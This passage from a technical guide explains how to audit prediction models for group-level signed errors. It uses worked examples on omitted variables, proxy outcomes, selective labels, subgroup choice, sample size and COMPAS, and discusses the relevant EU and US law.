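But the model with the indicator gives different predictions for people with the same true value if they belong to different groups. At z = 2.5, its average prediction over the noise is 1.68 for a member of A and 3.32 for a member of B, while the model without the indicator predicts 2.63 for both. Khani and Liang call this difference in treatment "counterfactual loss discrepancy", and for signed errors it equals the size of the indicator's coefficient. It grows with the noise, from zero when the reading is perfect to the full group difference of 3 when the reading is worthless, because the model relies more on group averages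 when the reading is less informative.

How much this should count against the indicator is debatable. Khani and Liang themselves report the objection that nobody can define what a person would have been like as a member of another race or sex. An auditor also cannot calculate the discrepancy directly, because the data contain only the readings, not the true values.

The indicator has a more practical drawback when the groups change. Suppose that after the model is in use, A's average rises from 1 to 4, the same as B's. The model without the indicator now under-predicts by 0.26 in both groups. The model with the indicator is still right on average for B, but it under-predicts by 1.64 for A because it still treats membership of A as a sign of a low true value.

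Retraining on old and new data together removes this gap slowly. After K new batches, each as large as the original data, roughly 1/(K + 1) of the gap remains. Khani and Liang found the same slow decline when they reweighted their real datasets to give the groups equal averages. A developer with enough new data can avoid the delay by training only on the new data.

### Curved models: a difference in spread is enough

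In a linear model, groups with the same average for the omitted variable have no error gap, even if its spread differs between them. In models for yes/no outcomes, a difference in spread can create a gap because the relationship between the features and the risk is a curve.

In a probit model, a person's risk is Φ(index), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose everyone has the same recorded features, which contribute −1.5 to the index. An omitted variable also contributes to the index. It averages zero in both groups, but it is zero for everyone in group A and normally distributed with a variance of 3 in group B.

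Fu and colleagues give the formula for averaging a probit risk over a normal omitted variable. With a mean of zero and a variance of v, the average risk is Φ(−1.5 / √(1 + v)):

- In A, v = 0 and the average risk is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%.
- In B, v = 3 and the average risk is Φ(−0.75) = 22.7%.

Everyone has the same recorded features, so any model that uses only those features must predict the same risk for everyone. If the groups are equal in size, the best prediction is 14.7%. The mean error is then +8 percentage points in A and −8 in B.

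This happens because the curve bends upward at low risks, so an increase in the index raises the risk by more than an equal decrease lowers it. In B, a person one standard deviation above the average of the omitted variable has a risk of 59%, and a person one standard deviation below it has a risk of 0.06%. These two risks average about 30%, far above the 6.7% risk of a person at the average.

The direction of the error depends on the group's position on the curve. At an index of +1.5, the average risk is 93.3% in A and 77.3% in B, so a common prediction would be too low for A and too high for B. At an index of zero, both groups average 50% and neither has an error.

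The probit proof of Fu and colleagues assumes equal variances, so it does not cover this effect. An auditor who suspects that a risk model omits a particular variable should therefore compare that variable's spread between the groups, as well as its average.

The same applies to models in which features multiply the outcome, as in many insurance-pricing models. If the logarithm of expected cost includes an omitted variable that is normally distributed with a mean of zero, a group in which that variable has a variance of 1 has an average cost 65% higher than an otherwise identical group in which it is always zero.

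### When low loss limits group errors

The model in the probit example has no features that differ between groups, but real models often have dozens of features, many of which do. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) asked when ordinary training, with no fairness correction, gives good calibration within groups.

They compare the model with a "calibrated Bayes score", which is the true event rate among people with the same recorded features and group. This score can use group membership even if the model is not allowed to. It cannot use the omitted variable, so it can be far from a perfect prediction for any individual. The model's excess risk is its average loss minus the average loss of the calibrated Bayes score, both taken over the whole population.

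The theorem applies to yes/no outcomes and to any score based on the recorded features, however the developer obtained it. The loss function has to penalize errors at least in proportion to their square, belong to a family called Bregman divergences and satisfy a condition that makes the true event rate the best prediction. Squared loss and logistic loss both qualify. The calibration gap is the average distance between a prediction and the actual event rate among people with the same prediction in the same group. Liu and colleagues prove that

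calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk / κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared loss. For squared loss, their proof gives a tighter bound on the calibration gap, with 1 in place of 4. For a single group with share p, the proof bounds the gap by √(excess risk / p). A group's mean error cannot be larger in size than its calibration gap, so the theorem limits mean errors too.

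The probit example shows how much the square root matters. Predicting 14.7% for everyone gives an average squared loss of 0.1252. The best score predicts 6.7% in A and 22.7% in B, and its loss is 0.1188. The excess risk is therefore 0.0064, about 5% of the model's loss. Its square root is 0.08, which equals the size of the error in each group. A developer might think a rival model's 5% reduction in loss unimportant, but here it corresponds to errors of eight percentage points for everyone.

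Low excess risk limits calibration gaps less tightly in small groups. An excess risk of 0.0001 limits the average calibration gap to 1 percentage point over the whole population, but allows a gap of up to 10 points in a group that makes up 1% of it.

Liu and colleagues also split the excess risk under squared loss into three parts, and this split answers most directly whether more data or a stronger model would help:

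| Part of the excess risk | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The model's loss above that of the best model of its type | More training data |
| The loss of the best model of its type above that of the best possible use of the recorded features | A more flexible type of model |
| The variation in true event rates between groups among people with the same recorded features | Features that carry the missing information, or the group itself |

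In the probit example, the bottom row contains all of the excess risk of 0.0064. An omitted variable adds to that row when it gives one group a higher event rate than another among people with the same recorded features. The row is zero if the recorded features identify the group, or if the event rate doesn't depend on the group once the features are known.

A lower bound shows that the square root is unavoidable in general. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which the best model has a simple linear form and the features fully determine the group. For any linear score learned from n cases, there is a fixed chance that the calibration gap is at least of order 1/√n, even though the excess risk of ordinary training is usually at most of order 1/n. Halving the calibration gap in these problems takes about four times as much data. For a group with share p, the corresponding bound is of order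 1/√(pn). These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how a typical dataset behaves.

On real data, ordinary training did fairly well. Liu and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether 48,842 people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000. Leaving out the group variable made calibration by gender and by race only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped at every tenth of the score. Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard, however. The dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so removing the gender column removes little information about gender. When Liu and colleagues used fewer features, the loss and the differences between groups at the same score increased, which is consistent with the theorem.

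A similar result for neural networks covers many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, points out that a predictor close enough to everyone's true risk is multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that minimizing loss over sufficiently large networks achieves multicalibration for every group that a smaller network can define.

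There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) argues that the proof assumes a perfect optimizer for an intractable problem, and reports that loss minimization often fell short of multicalibration in its experiments. Second, a network can define groups only from the features it receives, so the guarantee does not cover groups that those features cannot distinguish. Those groups are the most exposed to an omitted variable.

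### A more accurate model with larger group errors

The theorem of Liu and colleagues puts an upper limit on group errors, but a more accurate model can still have larger group errors than a less accurate one, as Ye and Li showed with their random forest and linear model. Their simulated outcome depends on five continuous features through linear terms, a sine, a square and a product. Two yes/no features, labelled gender and ethnicity for illustration, shift the outcome by −0.7 for men and +0.8 for Black people, with a further +0.4 for Black men. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the forest's group errors could be larger than the linear model's even when both models used the two group features.

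The reason is easiest to see when the four combinations of gender and ethnicity are equally common and the continuous features have the same distribution in each. The linear model then misses the curved terms, which adds about 0.7 to its mean squared error. But those terms average zero in every group, so missing them doesn't change the mean error in any group. The only group difference the model misses is the extra 0.4 for Black men, which leaves a mean error of plus or minus 0.1 in each of the four groups. The ceiling for a model this inaccurate would be about 0.84.

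A random forest is more accurate because it can follow the curves. However, unlike least squares with an indicator for the group, its fitting procedure does not force the errors within a group to sum to zero. A tree separates men from women only where it splits on gender. Elsewhere, its predictions average over both, which pulls each group's predictions toward the other's.

Without the two group features, the forest's flexibility does not reduce the group errors. Under the same assumptions, no model can do better than add the average shift of 0.15 to everyone's prediction, which is 0.85 too high for white men and 0.65 too low for Black women. Ye and Li observed this limit when they used regression trees to search for the remaining errors. Without the group features, the trees barely reduced the average errors within groups.

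## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the data to audit

An auditor can miss a large group error by comparing predictions with the wrong outcome, using categories that are too broad, or working from records that leave people out. The choice of outcome comes first because each error is the difference between a prediction and the outcome.

### The outcome

Many models predict a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the user wants to know. If both are on the same scale, then for each person

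prediction − true outcome = (prediction − proxy) + (proxy − true outcome)

An audit that compares predictions with the proxy can measure only the first bracket. If the proxy understates the true outcome more in one group than in another, that difference is in the second bracket, and more data on the proxy will not reveal it.

This happened with a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, the same score behind the synthetic records that Modenesi and colleagues audited. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The model uses one year's claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs. The hospital automatically identified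 patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its care program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on cost and then on illness:

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
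| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score would have passed an audit against cost, because Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score. But they were considerably sicker. Diagnosis counts depend partly on how often people see a doctor, so laboratory results and vital signs are an important check. These measurements showed that Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

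Cost and illness diverge because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more conditions than White patients but only 12% higher costs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients as possible reasons, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

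A simulation of the effect on the program replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and tested them on held-out data. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

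| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and conditions they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the predicted outcome, to an index of cost and health, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

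Cost is a suitable outcome for auditing a formula that sets payments to insurers, like the one Zink and Rose studied, because the formula is meant to predict cost. For a care program, the auditor should look for a measure closer to need, and preferably several, because each has its own faults. For example, operations to restore blood flow may reflect which patients doctors prefer to operate on, as Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023) note in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, a checklist for judging prediction models.

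A score in dollars can't be compared directly with a number of chronic conditions to give a signed error. The auditor can instead compare illness between groups at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or first convert the score into a predicted number of conditions, as Modenesi and colleagues did. After the conversion, only the group errors are informative.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

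A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and their recorded features are identical. In each group, half would default at a rate of 10% and the other half at 30%, so the true default rate is 20% in both. A loan officer interviews the applicants and can tell which half each one belongs to, but nobody records the interviews. The officer approves everyone in A but only the safer half of B. Among approved loans, the default rate is 20% in A and 10% in B.

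The table shows what an audit of two models would find, with errors in percentage points.

| Predicted default rate | Errors on approved loans | Errors on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for both groups | 0 in A, +10 in B | 0 in A, 0 in B |
| 20% for A, 10% for B | 0 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, −10 in B |

The audit shows an error for the model that predicts 20% for everyone, though that error does not exist among applicants, and it misses the other model's real error among applicants. A bank would get the other model by fitting it to approved loans with group membership as a feature.

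The officer was harsher on B, yet the second model is too lenient toward B. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this "bias reversal" in *Bias In, Bias Out* and prove that it holds more generally. They assume that the decision-maker applies a stricter standard to one group and uses information missing from the data, and that the model learns only from cases with a known outcome. Under these assumptions, as the decision-maker's bias against a group increases, the model's predictions for that group become more favourable or stay the same.

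The main example is police searches, where bias against a group means searching more of its members. If police search nearly everyone in one group, the records are close to a random sample of that group. In the other group, police search mostly people whose behaviour looks suspicious, so a model fitted to those searches over-predicts how many of its members carry contraband.

The result reverses if the bank treats missing outcomes as bad ones and counts rejected applicants as having failed to repay. B's repayment rate then appears to be 45% instead of 80%, and a model fitted to those records reproduces the officer's harshness. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained to imitate the human decision also reproduces the bias. Before guessing the direction of the error, an auditor therefore needs to know how the records classify rejected applicants.

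*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies filling in the missing outcomes with another model, which works only if the recorded features carry enough information. Here, a model fitted to B's approved loans would predict a 10% default rate for the rejected half too. Without further assumptions, that half could default at any rate from 0% to 100%, so B's overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an auditor can still learn about accuracy and fairness from such data. The bank could also approve a random 100 of the rejected applicants from B. About 30 would default, which would expose the error at a known cost.

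Hospitals also select which patients enter intensive care. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used hospital records to estimate the risk of death at which patients were admitted. The estimated threshold was 6.4% for Asian patients, 4.7% for White patients and 3.9% for Black patients. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but differences like these mean that an audit restricted to intensive care compares groups admitted at different levels of risk.

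Using a model can also change the outcomes. If a care program prevents illness among the patients with the highest scores, an accurate score will seem to over-predict for them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

### Which groups, and how finely divided

Auditors usually start with attributes named in law and policy, such as sex, age and ethnicity. To find others, an auditor can list the variables the model probably lacks and ask which groups differ in them after allowing for the recorded features. These groups need not be demographic. For example, Zink and Rose's groups were people with and without mental health or substance use disorders.

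Opposite errors can cancel within a broad category as well as across a whole population. An example comes from PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for predicting ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In *PREVENT Equation Performance*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the equations on 542,848 members of a health system in Southern California. They divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so a ratio above 1 means over-prediction.

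| Group | People | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 |

Researchers often merge Asian people and Pacific Islanders into one category. Weighted by the groups' sizes and event rates, the merged ratio would be about 1.15, which indicates over-prediction, even though the equations under-predict Pacific Islanders' risk by 14%. Accuracy also varies widely within the category "Asian". The equations are nearly accurate for Filipino patients but over-predict risk by 39% for Korean patients.

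Audits often have to merge small groups with others. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) tested a COVID-19 risk score on data that included only 14 Pacific Islander patients, and grouped them with the Asian patients. No method could have measured the error for 14 people with any precision, but the merged figure gives almost no information about them. It is better to keep the most detailed group labels in the data and state which groups are too small to test.

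Errors can also cancel across two attributes. Suppose two ethnic groups are the same size, and each is half men and half women. The errors are +5 for men and −5 for women in one group, and −5 for men and +5 for women in the other. The mean error is then zero for men, for women and for each ethnic group, so the errors are visible only when each combination of sex and ethnicity is checked separately. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, cites a finding by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that chest X-ray classifiers missed diagnoses most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even when the classifiers ranked patients very well overall.

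However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 cells. In a dataset of 10,000 people, an ethnic group making up 1% of the total would average about 12 people per cell. The auditor should choose the combinations in advance, prioritizing those where an omitted variable is plausible.

### When group labels are missing

Asking people directly is usually the best way to get group labels, but some do not answer. Almost a quarter of the Asian adults studied by Au and colleagues did not specify an ethnicity. Dropping people who don't answer biases the audit if they differ from those who do.

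In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested the equations on 361,778 patients in Northern California and reported calibration slopes, which measure how steeply observed risk rises with predicted risk. They interpreted a slope below 1 as over-prediction, although a slope is not a mean error. The slope was 0.71 for the 22,386 patients of unknown race or ethnicity, lower than for any labelled broad group. Shorter follow-up may explain part of this, since it leaves less time to observe events, but the unlabelled patients were still not a random sample of the rest.

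An auditor can always calculate the mean error for people with no group label, because that requires only their predictions and outcomes. These people belong in the results as a separate group, so that the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the people audited, still add up to the overall error.

The auditor can also link records by looking up each person's label in another source, such as a health register. People who have moved or changed their names are harder to match, so they drop out more often. The two sources may also define groups differently. Siddique and colleagues point out that a person's own description of their race and someone else's classification of it have different meanings.

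Auditors can also infer labels from names and addresses. A common US method combines how often people with a given surname belong to each group with the make-up of the neighbourhood. Mistakes in these labels mix the groups. Take the earlier case in which A is 80% of the population with a mean error of +1, and B is 20% with −4. Suppose the method labels 10% of A as B and 30% of B as A, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors. The people labelled A then have a mean error of +0.62 and those labelled B have −2.18, so a gap of 5 looks like 2.8. In general,

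apparent gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the fractions of the people labelled A and B who really belong to those groups. Here they are 0.92 and 0.64. An auditor who knows both fractions, for instance from a survey of a small sample, can divide by 0.56 and recover the gap of 5.

This correction fails when the labelling mistakes are related to the model's errors, which is likely when the labels are based on addresses. Members of B who live in mostly-A neighbourhoods may be richer and healthier than the rest of B. Suppose the model's error is −1.2 for the members of B labelled A and −5.2 for the others, so that the average for B is still −4. The apparent gap is now 3.8, and the correction raises it to 6.8, well above the true gap. An auditor who has a sample with self-reported labels can check for this by comparing the model's errors for correctly and incorrectly labelled people.

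### What the law permits

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not age or sex. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception for bias detection, but only for providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

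Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only to look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. In every case the processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary", a standard that the final political agreement reinstated, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The organisation must meet six conditions:

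- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
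- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from sending ethnicity labels to an outside auditor. The auditor could instead supply code for the company to run, and get back only group averages. The deletion rule makes repeat audits harder, so the company should save the aggregate results before it deletes the labels.

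The permission already applies, but the duty of providers of high-risk systems to check for bias starts later, on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to audit for anyone else.

In the United States, the rules vary by sector. In lending, Regulation B has long barred most creditors from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. This is one reason lenders infer applicants' race and sex. From 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer recognizes discrimination based on effects alone, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* explains, though courts may disagree with that reading of the law. The change weakens one legal reason to audit for group errors but doesn't prohibit such audits. A separate rule of May 2026 means lenders will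 collect fewer group labels. It raises the threshold at which they must collect data on small-business loans from 100 to 1,000 loans a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

### The sample

The audit needs held-out data, because errors on the data used to fit the model can be artificially small, as with the random forest that showed half the true gap. Splitting individual records at random is not enough if the same patient or hospital appears in many records. Modenesi and colleagues assign whole units, such as hospitals, to one of three sets: 40% for developing models, 30% for deciding which groups to examine and 30% for measuring errors. They read the outcomes in the last set only once, after fixing every other choice.

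Recent data are better, but testing long-term predictions requires data old enough to show the outcomes. To test ten-year risks, Au and colleagues had to start with people enrolled in 2009. An auditor could check events in the first two years instead, but those are a proxy for ten-year risk and may relate to it differently in each group.

The sample should also come from the place where the model is used. Asian people made up 3% of the study that developed PREVENT but 22.5% of the patients Yan and colleagues tested it on. Such a difference changes the overall mean error even if every group's error stays the same. The group errors can change too, because an omitted variable may be more closely related to the recorded features in one place than in another.

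Incomplete records can make even a local sample unrepresentative. Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients because at least one predictor was missing, often a cholesterol or kidney test. People without these tests probably see doctors less often, and the proportion of untested people may differ between groups. Excluding them is reasonable if clinics use the equations only for patients with complete results. If a clinic fills in missing values and scores everyone, the audit should do the same.

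## Measuring errors in known groups and searching for unknown ones

Once the auditor has chosen an outcome, the groups and a held-out sample, they can measure each group's error with simple arithmetic. Judging how much of the measured error is due to chance is harder, and finding groups with large errors that nobody thought to list is harder still.

### Mean errors for named groups

For each person, subtract the outcome from the prediction. Then work through each group:

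1. Average the errors to get the group mean error.
2. Divide the standard deviation of the errors by the square root of the number of people. This is the standard error, which measures how far the average typically strays from its true value by chance.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean error to get a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples.
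4. To compare two groups, subtract one mean error from the other. The standard error of this gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.
5. Repeat the calculation within bands of predicted value.

Suppose an auditor tests the medical-cost model that omits chronic conditions, in the version where both groups have the same ages. The auditor has data on 800 people from A and 200 from B, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 ($1,000) within each group. A's mean error is +1.0 ± 0.7, based on a standard error of 10/√800, or 0.35. B's mean error is −4.0 ± 1.4, based on a standard error of 0.71.

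The table gives the results in hundreds of dollars, in a form that an audit report could copy. It assumes that ages follow a normal curve and that the sample averages equal the true averages. The last column is the size of error that a sample this large would detect 80% of the time.

| Cases | People | Average prediction | Average outcome | Mean error | Detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
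| Everyone | 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Group A | 800 | 24.0 | 23.0 | +1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 200 | 24.0 | 28.0 | −4.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Gap (A minus B) | | 0.0 | −5.0 | +5.0 ± 1.5 | 2.2 |
| A, lower half of predictions | 400 | 22.4 | 21.4 | +1.0 ± 1.0 | 1.4 |
| A, upper half of predictions | 400 | 25.6 | 24.6 | +1.0 ± 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B, lower half of predictions | 100 | 22.4 | 26.4 | −4.0 ± 2.0 | 2.8 |
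| B, upper half of predictions | 100 | 25.6 | 29.6 | −4.0 ± 2.0 | 2.8 |

The overall mean error has the narrowest interval, so on its own it would look like strong evidence that the model is fine.

Here the errors are the same in both halves because the number of conditions is unrelated to age. In other models, a group's errors can be positive in one band and negative in another, and cancel in the group average. The auditor should choose the cut-offs before looking at the outcomes and use the same ones for every group. The bands must divide people by prediction, not by outcome, because even a perfect risk model seems to under-predict for people who had the event and over-predict for people who did not.

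People with identical predictions belong in the same band. A preliminary version of *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of software that detects faked videos, reported significant differences in calibration between demographic groups. Those differences came from an estimator that mishandled tied scores. With a corrected estimator, every group's measured calibration error fell by a factor of two to four, and every interval for a difference between groups included zero.

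### How many people a group needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a given mean error with a 95% interval, a group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the errors / size of the error)²

people, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, detecting an error of 1 takes about 784 people in the group, and detecting an error of 0.5 takes four times as many. Group A just passes. Group B, with 200 people, would have only a 29% chance of revealing an error of 1, though it easily reveals an error of 4.

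An auditor can instead choose the width of the interval and calculate how many people it requires. For a continuous outcome, *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* gives this number as the variance that the model leaves unexplained, divided by the square of the desired standard error. An interval of ±0.5 for group B would need about 1,540 people. In that study of stroke patients, estimating the overall mean error required only 31 people, compared with 769 for the share of variance explained. Mean errors can be estimated with relatively few people, but the requirement applies to each group separately.

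A sample that is large enough overall can be too small for a minority group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 patients meets a standard minimum for developing the model but includes only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. If 20% of patients had the event, the interval around the mean error would be roughly ±12 percentage points for the group of 40 and ±22 points for the group of 13.

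In a small sample, even a correct model can look miscalibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a guide to sample size, simulates 100 studies of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. The outcomes are generated from the model's own predictions, so the model is exactly right, yet the estimated calibration curves scatter around the true line. In a study of this size, even the interval for the overall mean error is almost ±10 percentage points.

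Comparing error rates, such as the share of events a model misses, usually requires more people than comparing mean errors. *KAISEN* estimates that detecting a gap of 5 percentage points in error rates with 80% power takes about 8,000 people per group. For a gap of 5 points in mean error, at an event rate of 10%, the formula above gives about 565 per group. One reason is that a miss rate uses only the people who had the event.

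For yes/no outcomes, the number of events matters as well as the number of people. In their checklist, Siddique and colleagues ask whether each racial and ethnic group had enough outcomes to assess separately. When they applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations, an older US formula for cardiovascular risk, they found no confidence intervals for the ratio of expected to observed events and concluded that calibration could not be firmly compared between Black and White people.

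### Related records and many groups

The calculations so far treat every error as independent, but patients at the same clinic often have related errors because they share doctors, equipment and recording habits. Suppose the 200 people in B come from ten clinics with 20 patients each, and differences between clinics account for 5% of the variance in their errors. The variance of the mean error grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, which widens B's interval from ±1.4 to ±1.9. With only ten clinics, the standard error is also uncertain, and allowing for that widens the interval to about ±2.2.

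An auditor can account for this by computing standard errors that treat each clinic as one unit, or by resampling whole clinics. Repeated records of one person should also be grouped by person. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares hospital readmissions in two groups, whose 43 and 31 readmitted encounters came from only 38 and 24 patients.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model has no error in any of 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the groups. With 20 groups, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and B's interval widens from ±1.4 to ±2.1. This correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors tend to be correlated.

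### Finding no error and ruling one out

An interval that includes zero does not show that the error is zero. If B's mean error had been −0.5 ± 1.4, the data would be consistent with an under-prediction of $190 per person. An audit can rule out an error of size t only if the whole interval lies between −t and +t. If the true error is zero, the audit needs about 1,050 people in the group for an 80% chance of ruling out an error of 1, a third more than it needs to detect an error of that size.

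Each result therefore belongs in one of three categories: an error larger than t, an error smaller than t, or too little data to tell. Many audits skip the last category and compare the estimate itself with a fixed limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives an example using models trained on criminal-justice data. In a small group defined by several attributes, an audit with a fixed limit on the difference in positive prediction rates would have reported a violation, but the interval was too wide to support that conclusion.

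Numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, can also change verdicts near the limit. *Same Model, Different People* repeats audits of the same models under different settings. One comparison covered 60 pass-fail verdicts. Of the 17 whose intervals contained the limit of 0.05, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The contrast is large, although the verdicts share records and so are not independent tests.

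### What AUC, accuracy and absolute error miss

Many evaluations report performance by group without reporting signed errors. The most common measure for risk models is the AUC, the probability that a random person who has the event gets a higher score than one who does not. A group's AUC depends only on the order of its predictions, so adding ten points to every member's risk leaves it unchanged. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, make this point about skin-cancer detectors. A model can separate cancers from harmless moles equally well in two groups and still overstate the risk in one of them.

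Accuracy is the share of cases on the correct side of a threshold, and it counts false alarms and misses the same way. Absolute error ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low. In the cost example, the model under-predicts B's costs by $400 per person. But if the errors follow a normal curve, the average absolute error is 8.0 in A and 8.6 in B, a 7% difference that would worry few people.

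One real example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used data on defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its comparison by race became famous, but it also compared women and men. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

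*Fairness by Gender*, a student case study from Elements of Data Science, gives the full counts for 7,214 of these defendants. In the table, accuracy and the rates for each range of scores follow from those counts.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,395 | 5,819 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, with scores of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who scored 5 or more | 32.1% | 32.4% |
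| Share of reoffenders who scored below 5 | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Reoffending rate among those who scored 5 or more | 51.3% | 63.5% |
| Reoffending rate among those who scored below 5 | 24.3% | 33.0% |

The difference between women and men appears only in the bottom two rows, which compare them in the same range of scores. An auditor who looked only at the error rates would conclude that COMPAS works equally well for both sexes. The case study also finds that women reoffended less than men at every individual score, and that they received scores one to two points higher than men with the same reoffending rate.

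COMPAS scores must be converted to probabilities before their signed errors can be measured. Suppose a judge assigns every defendant the overall reoffending rate for their score range, which is 61.4% for scores of 5 or more and 31.2% for lower scores. In the upper range, the judge would overestimate women's reoffending rate by 10.1 percentage points and underestimate men's by 2.2, a gap of 12.3 ± 4.4 points. In the lower range, the judge would overestimate women's rate by about 7 points and underestimate men's by 1.8. The average error in each range is zero by construction, and men's errors are smaller because men make up about four fifths of the defendants.

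Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file, which the case study uses, kept reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but dropped comparable people who had not reoffended, raising the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate among people who scored 5 or more from 61% to 52%, but barely changes accuracy or the error rates. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore probably too high for both sexes, and the gap between them could be somewhat different. ProPublica's figures of 47.5% and 61.2% are probably more reliable, because the method behind them counts each person only for as long as the records cover them.

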